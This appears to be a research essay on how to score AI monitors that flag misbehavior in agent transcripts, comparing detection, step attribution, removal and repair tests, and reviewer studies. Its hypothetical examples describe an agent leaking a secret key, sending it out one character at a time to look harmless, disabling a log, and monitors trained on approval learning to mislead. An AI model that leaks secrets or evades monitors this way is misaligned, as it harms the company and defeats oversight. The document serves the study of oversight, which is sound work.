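The direction of the error matters to a reviewer. If the monitor cites step 12, a reviewer who keeps reading will reach the upload at step 31, but if it cites step 40, the reviewer has to realize that the problem came earlier and read backwards.

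Yeadon and colleagues also show that a detection score can rise without a similar gain in attribution. When they gave the monitors the correct answer, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of errors located exactly rose only from 0.26 to 0.38, and flags that came too late became more common. A simple program that compared only final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 but could not have located any errors.

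### Correcting for lucky guesses

Monitors A and B may have cited some of the right steps by luck. Suppose every run has 50 steps, and a citation counts as right if it is within two steps of the fault in either direction. Five steps then count as right, so a random guess is right about 10% of the time, or slightly less if the fault is near the start or end of the run.

Yeadon and colleagues correct for luck by imagining a monitor that flags the same cases but picks the step at random. They then calculate:

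skill = (actual score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

A citation can be correct by chance only in a flagged run, so the chance score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for monitor A and 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for monitor B. Skill is (0.50 − 0.09) ÷ 0.91 = 0.45 for A and (0.72 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92 = 0.70 for B. Missed runs still lower these scores. If the evaluator counts only flagged runs, skill is 0.51 for A and 0.89 for B.

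The correction changes little on 50-step runs, but it can reverse a conclusion on short runs. In a six-step run, a window of two steps either way covers about two thirds of the run on average. Monitor A's chance score would then be about 0.60, so its actual score of 0.50 would be worse than guessing.

A wider window also makes monitors look better than they are. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted flags within one step of the label, the score of monitors that weren't given the answer rose from 26% to 37%. But the chance score also rose, from about 8% to 21%, so skill stayed at 0.20. The higher score therefore isn't evidence that the monitors had nearly found the error.

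Random guessing may be too easy a standard, because faults are not spread evenly through a run. If agents tend to leak data near the end, a monitor could beat 10% by always citing a late step. Duan and colleagues compare their program with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step, and with a model that has learned only where faults usually occur. A monitor should beat the best of these before anyone concludes that it used the content of the run to find the fault.

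### Steps, passages and kinds of fault

An evaluator has to decide how close a citation must be to count. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* treats this as a clinical decision and warns against a rigid rule, since a radiologist and a surgeon can agree on a tumor without agreeing on its exact center. For a transcript, a sensible test is whether a reviewer who opened the cited step would see the fault. Step 30, where we supposed the agent opened the configuration file, would pass because the upload is on the next line. But a step can contain thousands of lines of output, and then even the right step number may not help much. Every monitor should be scored by the same rule, or the comparison will favor the one with the more lenient rule.

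If a monitor ranks several steps by suspicion, the evaluator can give partial credit. Chen and colleagues use two scores for rankings. One counts how often the right item comes first. The other is the reciprocal rank, 1 ÷ the position of the right item, averaged over all runs. If the upload is third on the list, that run scores 1/3. Dropping from first to second place halves a run's reciprocal rank, although a reviewer might need only another minute to open the second step.

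When a monitor quotes a passage, the evaluator can measure how much it overlaps with the passage that a person marked as the fault. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* uses the Dice coefficient to compare the outlines that readers drew with the true position of a lesion, and accepts a score of at least 0.5. For text, it would be:

overlap = 2 × words in both passages ÷ (words quoted + words in the marked passage)

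Suppose the upload command is 20 words long. A 30-word quotation that contains the whole command scores 2 × 20 ÷ 50 = 0.80. A 400-word quotation that contains it scores about 0.10, which is reasonable because the reviewer would have to search the quotation for the command. However, the score counts every word equally, so a monitor that quoted 19 of the 20 words but left out the name of the configuration file would score 0.97, although that name may be the only sign that the file mattered.

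Whether the monitor names the right kind of fault needs its own score. Accuracy can mislead, since a monitor that called every fault a careless deletion would score well if most faults were careless deletions. Duan and colleagues avoid this by calculating a score for each of their 14 kinds of error and averaging the scores, so a rare kind counts as much as a common one.

This score depends on how good the list of fault kinds is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, people sorted physics errors into categories, but about three quarters of their choices fell into two categories. The researchers dropped the categories from the main study. Before testing a monitor on a list of faults, a company should check that its engineers can use the list consistently.

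A monitor can cite the right step, quote the right command and name the right kind of fault, but still misdescribe the harm. In the example where the monitor warned that the uploaded file revealed the layout of the company's servers, it could have scored perfectly on all three measures while the key stayed valid. Someone has to grade the monitor's written explanation to catch this error.

### Grading written reasons

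A rubric breaks a correct explanation into parts that graders can check separately. For the 50-step run, they might check whether the rationale mentions the upload, states that the file contained a secret key, and explains that outsiders could use the key. They might also check whether it makes any false claims. The person who labeled the run would write a model answer for the graders.

In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, three radiologists instead gave each explanation one rating for factual correctness. A single rating is quicker, but it can hide a decisive error. For example, a rationale might receive a high mark if it describes nine routine steps correctly and is wrong only about the key. Both methods measure whether a rationale is true, so neither shows whether it is faithful.

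Using language models as graders saves money, but a company needs to know how well they agree with people. Raw agreement can be misleading when most rationales get the same grade. Suppose a person and a model each pass 90% of rationales. They would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, their Cohen's kappa, calculated with the formula used above for skill, is only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, 92% of judgments of whether a solution was coherent were identical. The researchers dropped the question because they learned almost nothing from it.

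Their main study also compared labels from people and AI models. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after further exchanges. People and models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Agreement on a whole transcript's verdict is therefore weak evidence that an AI grader can judge attribution.

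The lead author settled disagreements by choosing between the proposed labels without seeing whether they came from people or models. Evaluators of monitors should also hide who or what proposed each label, as well as which monitor wrote each rationale. They could also use a grader from a different model family, since a model may accept mistakes that it would make itself.

### When the correct step is unclear

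People also often disagree about which step contains the error. In the pilot, six annotators labeled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution had an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if labels one step apart counted as agreement. If experts name the same step only half the time, a monitor that matches the label half the time may be as good as another expert.

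On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI models and the final label all agreed, the monitors located 38% of errors exactly, compared with 26% overall. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have come from doubtful labels. But experts are more likely to agree on obvious errors, which monitors would find more easily.

Some disagreement comes from how the right answer is defined. Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest false statement, even if it has no effect on the result. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues want the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. If a physics solution contains a misread height at step 2, but a separate mistake at step 7 determines the answer, the correct label is step 2 under the first definition and step 7 under the second. In the 50-step run, if the deletion at step 12 had broken a minor company rule, labeling the earliest fault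 would make the monitor's complaint about it correct. A company that wants to find the stolen key should instead label the step that introduced the harm.

Duan and colleagues let a label contain more than one step, so that more than one answer can count as correct. This suits cases where a reviewer could reasonably blame either the decision to upload a file or the upload itself. The evaluator then has to recalculate the chance score, because a guess is more likely to be right.

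A harmful act may also have several causes. Chen and colleagues require one main cause and allow an ordered chain of other contributing parts. They considered a plain list of causes, but thought that it would blur the difference between the root cause and the steps that merely passed its influence on, and would make people's labels less consistent. If the 50-step run had begun with a hidden instruction on a web page, that instruction might be the main cause and the opening of the configuration file part of the chain. They score the chain with:

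recall at K = chain parts among the monitor's top K candidates ÷ all chain parts

If a chain has three parts and two are among the top five candidates, recall at 5 is 0.67. In the benchmark, fewer than half of the unsafe runs from any source have a chain of a given type, and the chains average only about 1.5 parts. The benchmark is therefore a limited test of how well monitors would handle long, complicated causes.

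Some faults can't be pinned to a single step. An agent could send out a key one character at a time over 30 steps, each of which looks harmless. An evaluator could label the whole range and measure how much of it the monitor cites, using the same overlap formula as for passages. The evaluator could instead divide the transcript into blocks of, say, five steps and have the monitor rate every block, following a radiology method in which readers rate each region of an image separately. If an agent skips a required approval, the best label may be the first step it took that needed the approval.

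*AutoMonitor-Bench* notes that there are no fully verifiable labels even for the verdict, that is, whether a solution contains misbehavior at all. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planting the faults themselves, but monitors may then learn to recognize the edits.

### Removing the evidence

An evaluator can test whether a rationale is faithful without knowing what was wrong with the run. The evaluator removes the evidence that the monitor cited, runs the monitor again, and calculates:

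effect of the cited step = score for the full transcript − score without that step

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the 50-step run scores 85. If removing step 12 lowers the score to 40, the flag disappears and the complaint about the deletion was largely faithful, even though the deletion was harmless. If the score only falls to 83, something else raised it, and the evaluator can remove other steps in turn to find the cause. Chen and colleagues use a similar removal method to look for the cause of an agent's action instead of a monitor's flag.

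A monitor may still flag a transcript after the cited step is removed, even if its rationale was faithful. For example, if an agent uploads the same key twice, either upload may be enough to raise the flag. Removing a step can also make the flag disappear because the monitor may handle incomplete transcripts poorly. It is better to replace the cited step with a harmless one of similar length. The evaluator should also replace a few steps that the monitor did not cite, to measure how much replacement alone changes the score.

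Another version of the test leaves the agent's steps alone and changes a different clue. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors physics solutions, each with an answer described as correct. The monitors flagged error-free solutions 58 percentage points more often when this answer was false and contradicted the solution than when it was true. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, they attributed the flag to a step in the middle of the working, although the false answer had triggered it and the steps had not changed.

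The false answer could also suppress a correct diagnosis. In 177 cases, a monitor had correctly located the first error without seeing an answer. When the researchers gave it the solution's wrong conclusion as the correct answer, it passed the solution in 98 of them. A company could run a similar test on agent transcripts by changing only the agent's closing message, for example from "the task failed" to "everything passed the security check". If the flag disappears, the monitor was relying on the agent's account more than its rationale suggested.

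### Repairing the step

To test whether a rationale is true, the evaluator has to change what the agent did. The evaluator restores the agent's environment to its state just before the cited step, substitutes an action without the alleged fault, and lets the agent continue. If the agent keeps the temporary files at step 12 instead of deleting them, it will probably still upload the key at step 31, so the deletion does not explain the harm. If the evaluator instead redirects the upload to one of the company's own servers, the key does not reach an outsider.

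An agent may act differently each time, so the evaluator needs more than one run of each version. Suppose the key leaks in 16 of 20 runs of the original version, in 15 of 20 after a repair at step 12, and in one of 20 after a repair at step 31. Only the repair at step 31 clearly reduces the leaks.

The repair has to be small, and the substitute action should do the same legitimate work as the original. Stopping the agent at step 3 would also prevent the leak, even if step 3 was not the fault. If either of two faults would cause the harm on its own, repairing only one will not prevent it, so the evaluator has to repair both together.

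Repair tests also miss faults that did no damage. In 24 of the physics solutions, the final answer was right despite an error in the reasoning, so correcting the error would not have changed the answer. Similarly, if an agent tries to upload a key and the server refuses the connection, a repair has no leak to prevent, but a reviewer still needs to know about the attempt.

### Testing the rationale on reviewers

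A rationale can be true and faithful but too long or obscure to help anyone. The most direct test of its value is whether reviewers make better decisions with it than without it. Kayser and colleagues used this test with X-rays after considering two alternatives. They could have asked people which explanations they preferred, but they cite earlier research in which preferences did not match how well people could predict a model's behavior. They could also have tested those predictions directly, but they thought this was unsuitable for radiology because the findings are too nuanced.

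For monitors, one group of reviewers would see only the flags, and another would see the same flags with rationales. Each reviewer would decide whether the run was bad, name the fault and say what needed repair. The flags should include false alarms and correct flags with wrong reasons, and the evaluator should report results for each type separately. Otherwise, if 90% of the flags were correct, rationales that led reviewers to accept every flag would look successful.

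Reviewers could also take part in both conditions, as the doctors did, but a bad experience with one kind of rationale might affect how they treated the next. Kayser and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although all four used the same underlying model.

Such tests need many reviews. Suppose reviewers name the right repair in 70% of cases without rationales, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80% with them. By the standard formula, the company needs about 290 independent reviews in each group. At 48 minutes per review, that is 464 hours, or nearly 12 weeks for one full-time reviewer. The result would also apply mainly to similar reviewers and a similar mix of flags.

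### Cost, objectivity and gaming

If developers use one of these scores to choose or train monitors, the scores may improve without the monitors getting better at explaining faults. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* gives the example of a person who has to mark the position of the sun behind complete cloud cover. The person will cover the whole sky with marks if each correct mark earns a dollar and wrong marks cost nothing, but will make none if each wrong mark costs a dollar. A score for monitors has to penalize wrong citations, but not so heavily that a monitor cites nothing when it is unsure.

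| Measure | Cost | Objectivity | How a monitor could score well without explaining the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Low, once someone has labeled the runs | High if experts agree on the step | Cite the position where faults usually occur |
| Passage overlap | Moderate, because people must mark exact words | Fairly high, though people may mark different amounts of text | Quote the most alarming command in every run |
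| Kind of fault | Low | Depends on how clear the categories are | Guess the kind from the agent's task |
| Rubric | High with human graders, low with AI graders | Moderate | Write vaguely enough to fit several faults |
| Removal test | Low, with no need for labels | High | Cite so much that removing it leaves nothing to flag |
| Repair test | High, because the agent must run again many times | High when the harm is measurable | Cite an early step on which the whole task depends |
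| Test on reviewers | Highest | High for the decisions, but dependent on who takes part | Write persuasively, if most of the test flags are correct |

Sun and colleagues argue that a single index is not always enough, because different scores reflect different aspects of performance. But a company does not need to run every test on every transcript. It could score steps and kinds of fault on all its synthetic attacks, and run the removal test, which needs no labels, on a sample of real flags. A smaller test with reviewers could check whether monitors with better step scores also lead people to the right repair. If those monitors do not, the company should stop using the step score to choose between monitors.

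## Whether monitors should be scored on attribution

Monitor A flags more bad runs, but monitor B cites the right place more often. A company should prefer A if reviewers confirm nearly every correct flag, whatever its reason, but A can lose its advantage if they often dismiss flags with wrong reasons.

### A model of what reviewers catch

A simple model makes this exact:

share of bad runs caught = (share flagged with the right reason × confirmation rate for right reasons) + (share flagged with a wrong reason × confirmation rate for wrong reasons)

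Monitor A flags 50% of bad runs with the right reason and 40% with a wrong one, if we count only the place as the reason. For monitor B, the figures are 72% and 8%. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of correct flags with right reasons and half of those with wrong reasons:

A: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.675

B: 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.724

B therefore catches about five more of every 100 bad runs, although it flags ten fewer. The result changes if reviewers are more willing to confirm flags with wrong reasons.

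| Wrong-reason flags confirmed | Caught with A | Caught with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.475 | 0.684 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.724 |
| 65% | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| 80% | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.760 |

The break-even rate is about 65%, which is B's advantage in right-reason flags (0.22) times 0.95, divided by A's excess of wrong-reason flags (0.32). Above that rate, A catches more than B.

All of these confirmation rates are assumptions, because no study has measured them for agent transcripts. In the building experiment, people given wrong explanations were right 93% as often as people given correct ones, which would favor A. But the AI in that experiment was never wrong, while reviewers may see mostly false alarms. The escalation rate that GovAI wants companies to publish would be only an average across flags raised for right and wrong reasons.

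The rates also have to cover everything between the flag and the final decision. Suppose an AI filter passes on 80% of the correct flags with wrong reasons, and reviewers confirm 75% of those. The combined rate is 60%, which puts B slightly ahead. Without the filter, the rate would be 75% and A would be ahead.

If software blocks a run as soon as the monitor flags it, nobody has to confirm the flag. Monitor A then stops 90 of 100 bad runs and monitor B stops 80, provided the flags come in time, so the two can be compared on detection alone.

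### Confirming too few flags, or the wrong ones

A company could try to get past 65% by telling reviewers to confirm doubtful flags. The reviewers would then also confirm more false alarms, which the model leaves out.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate the two problems. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree. The wrong reliance level causes one kind of loss, and following the AI on the wrong cases causes another:

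reliance loss = (best possible score − best possible score at the person's reliance level) ÷ possible gain

discrimination loss = (best possible score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ possible gain

The possible gain is the best possible score minus the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better.

For example, take 100 flagged runs that a reviewer working alone would have judged harmless. Forty are bad, each correct decision earns one point, and the transcripts contain enough evidence to get all 100 right. A reviewer who always keeps their own judgment scores 60, so the possible gain is 40. If the reviewer confirms 40 flags but only 25 of those runs are bad, the score is 70. Forty is the ideal number of confirmations, so there is no reliance loss, but the score is 30 points short of 100, so the discrimination loss is 30 ÷ 40, or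 0.75. A more cautious reviewer who confirms 20 flags, all correctly, scores 80, with a reliance loss of 0.5 and no discrimination loss.

The cautious reviewer may only need to learn how often the monitor is right. The other reviewer needs help telling correct flags from false alarms, which accurate reasons might provide but more trust in the monitor would not.

When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law-school test questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, they found that participants had followed the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. This somewhat supports working on a monitor's reasons rather than on reviewers' general level of trust. The support is limited because the explanations in that experiment did not measurably reduce either loss. Guo and colleagues' framework also assumes that people form their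 own view before they see the AI's, but a reviewer usually sees the flag first.

### Time, repairs and training data

Wrong reasons can waste reviewers' time even when they confirm the flag. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for a correct flag that cites the right step and 40 minutes for one that cites the wrong step, A's correct flags would take 35 hours to review per 100 bad runs, and B's about 17. This difference will be a small part of total review time, though, if reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms.

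A confirmed flag can also lead to the wrong repair. Suppose reviewers confirm 70% of the wrong-reason flags but find the real fault in only half of those they confirm, while every confirmed right-reason flag leads to the right repair. A then has slightly more confirmed runs per 100 than B (75.5 compared with 74.0), but the company properly repairs only 61.5 runs with A, compared with 71.2 with B.

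Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested how much it helps to match the repair to the fault. They labeled the cause of each agent failure before seeing any repair results, then tried several repairs on each failure. For errors in carrying out a task, the matched repair was better software around the model, which returns error messages and allows retries. It raised success by 9.6 percentage points more than the other repairs did on average. For failures to follow a procedure, the matched repair was written instructions, which had no clear advantage (3.8 points, with an uncertainty range of −5.7 to 14.5). A stronger model rescued the most runs whatever the fault, and in about 60% of comparisons no single repair worked. Naming the kind of fault therefore helps with some repairs but not all.

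Attribution may matter more when the fault produces no error message. On one reading test, retrying with feedback fixed 77% of failures that had left an error signal and 1% of those that had not. The stolen key is like the second group, because the upload at step 31 succeeds and nothing in the agent's software will report a problem.

Where a repair is made can matter as much as what it changes. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) examined 30 failed runs of simulated household tasks in which changing one step was known to help. A language model read each log and chose a repair. Its choices improved the agent's success rate by 53 percentage points less than choices made by rerunning the agent with each option. Part of the gap arose because the log did not show what was inside closed containers. Given that information, the model found the right action but chose the best step in only 47%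 of runs, and its choices were still 19 points worse. These repairs were meant to finish a task, not to undo harm, so the figures do not apply directly to a security team.

Wrong reasons can also spoil the training data for the next monitor. If a reviewer confirms the 50-step run because of the deletion, a company that trains on confirmed flags may teach its new monitor to flag deletions. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, the whole run, including the stolen key, enters the data as an example of harmless behavior.

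Even with correct labels, training that rewards only the verdict may not teach a model to give good reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to judge which of two answers was better. Before training, one model's reasons covered about 25% of the reasons that people had given. Coverage fell to 21% after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37% when the reward for the verdict was multiplied by a score for the reasons. Models trained the second way also gave more accurate verdicts than those trained on verdicts alone.

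A monitor that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can easily be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer of two but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a much smaller model did so 44% of the time. On math problems, right answers with wrong working were very rare, because few wrong methods lead to the right number. A monitor's flag is closer to the choice between two answers than to the solution of a math problem.

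### Monitors that rely on accidental cues

When a monitor flags correctly but gives the wrong reason, the most worrying explanation is that it is reacting to something that only happens to accompany misbehavior. Such a monitor will fail when the two stop occurring together.

Agent runs contain many such coincidences. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Failed airline runs tended to be long, so transcript length alone ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 74% of the time. In the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter, and the figure was 46%, worse than guessing. Another detector, which compared each run's text with that of successful runs, fell from 81% to 55% on the same measure when a different language model played the customers.

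Models can also learn such cues in training. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to pick a tool based on a superficial cue in the prompt rather than on what the task needed. The habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the tool less than about 80% of the time. If monitors learn in a similar way, a company should check that no harmless action, such as deleting files, appears in nearly all the bad runs it uses to train a monitor.

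But a monitor can also detect the upload and describe it badly, so a wrong stated reason does not prove that it relied on a wrong cue. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that claims about how well a monitor works and claims about what drove a model's behavior need separate evidence. In one of their studies, a monitor read a model's reasoning and correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. A rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success did not show that reading the reasoning had helped.

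A high attribution score can come from an accidental cue. Across the tests in *Structural Baselines*, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

For these reasons, a company worried about accidental cues should use the removal test and try the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, which are both better tests for such cues than an attribution score. The arguments about dismissed flags and wrong repairs do not depend on how well the score detects accidental cues, because the complaint about step 12 misleads the reviewer whether or not the deletion caused the flag.

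### Disputed labels and runs with several faults

People often disagree about attribution labels, and some failures have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines* could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the paper labeled the point where it stopped.

Different repair tests can also disagree. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compared a test that reruns everything after the repaired step with one that keeps the later steps as they were. On the same group of faults, one gave a score of 0.14 and the other 0.59. The tests measure different things, so neither score is simply wrong. Liao and Liang found that the best step to repair can also depend on which agent finishes the run. In one failed run, the best repair was going to the fridge at step 0 when one model finished the run,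 and at step 20 when a larger model did.

This objection is weaker for many kinds of misbehavior than for ordinary failures. If an agent uploads a key, that step is harmful whichever model continues the run, whereas an agent that gives up has no single harmful step. A company can score attribution on synthetic attacks, where the harmful step is known, and leave out runs on which its experts disagree. Wang and colleagues excluded disputed examples from a set of creative-writing judgments, collecting labels from three people for each of 350 examples and keeping the 207 without disagreement. Scores calculated after such exclusions apply only to the clearer cases, which are probably also the easier ones.

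When a run has several real faults, a monitor can give a true reason and still be marked wrong because the label lists only one of them. For example, if an agent leaks a key and disables a log, a monitor that reports only the disabled log would be marked wrong under a label that lists only the leaked key. The evaluator should accept any real fault as a reason for the flag and separately record whether the monitor found the worst one. Wang and colleagues matched each model reason to at most one human reason, so a single vague complaint could not earn credit for several faults.

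### Reviewers who investigate afresh

If reviewers read the whole run regardless of what the monitor cites, the two confirmation rates will be about equal, and a monitor's value will depend on its detection rate. Guo and colleagues' framework supports this in theory, because an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who has already taken in both. A monitor's rationale helps only because real reviewers have limited time and attention.

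Those limits are severe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a review by METR and Redwood Research of one incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The review covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. It took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Routine flags will not get such a thorough review, since people read only a small share of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that AI agents have often made a first pass before people read those flags.

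### The risk of rewarding persuasion

A company that scores its monitors' reasons will probably also train the monitors to improve those scores. If the scores are based on reviewers' approval, the monitors may learn to give convincing reasons instead of correct ones.

An experiment with older models shows how this could happen. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval raised approval of programming answers by 14.3 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. People's error rate in judging the answers rose from 31% to 46%. Marusich and colleagues note that the misleading explanations Danry and colleagues studied could persuade people more than accurate ones, in which case approval would sometimes reward the worse reason.

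The remedy is to grade whether a reason is true, but AI graders can be too lenient. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. Although the jury had the code and a reference answer, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three models accepted a claim that certain characters would overflow a program's memory, though people rejected it as technically wrong. When the researchers required quotations from the code as evidence, the jury accepted almost nothing.

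Asking graders a more practical question may produce better grades. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had AI judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark and barely distinguished useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna ranked a random useful explanation above a random useless one 97% of the time. Another judge did so 92% of the time, but a third only 67%. For a monitor, a grader could ask whether undoing exactly what the rationale names as the problem would end the danger. Restoring the temporary files would not end it, because the key would still be valid.

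Comparisons of AI graders with people have given mixed results. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 documents and found the agreement between them too uncertain to rely on. In a larger check, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that an AI grader and a person agreed on 92% of 120 reasons, although the person could see the grader's labels.

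### Four ways to score and show reasons

A company that ranks monitors by detection alone assumes that reviewers confirm correct flags equally often whether the reason given is right or wrong. A joint score, which credits a correct flag only if the reason is right, suits reviewers who never confirm a flag given for the wrong reason. If the company scores detection and attribution separately, it can use whatever confirmation rates it measures.

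| Option | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | Automatic blocking, or reviewers who always read the whole run | Hides correct flags that reviewers may dismiss or misunderstand |
| Separate scores for detection and attribution | Most comparisons between monitors with human review | May not produce a clear winner without confirmation rates |
| Joint score | Training, or cases where a wrong reason is as bad as a missed run | Gives no credit for a correct flag that a reviewer could still use |
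| Flag with no reason shown | Reviewers who confirm most unexplained flags | Gives no guidance on where to look |

B would beat A on the joint score, 0.72 to 0.50, even in a system that blocks runs automatically, where A stops more of them. Attribution alone can also mislead. Li, Liu and colleagues tested AI judges on 245 difficult comparisons. When GPT-4o mini, an older model, chose correctly, its reason supported the choice 75% of the time, although that estimate came from few cases. It chose correctly so rarely that it gave a correct choice with a supporting reason in only 20% of all comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86% and 77%. A company that scores detection and attribution separately should therefore always publish the two scores together.

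Training is different because it requires a single reward. Wang and colleagues got good results by multiplying the two scores. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

Hiding the reasons can help if reviewers are good at checking unexplained flags. At the confirmation rates in the first example, reviewers catch 67.5 of 100 bad runs when they see monitor A's reasons. A flags 90 of those runs, so hiding its reasons would catch more only if reviewers confirmed more than 75% of its correct flags without them. For B, which gives better reasons, they would have to confirm more than about 90%. The company could hide the reasons from reviewers and still have the monitor write them for the company's own tests. If it stops asking for reasons altogether, the verdicts might change, because monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* changed their verdicts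 when they had to quote evidence.
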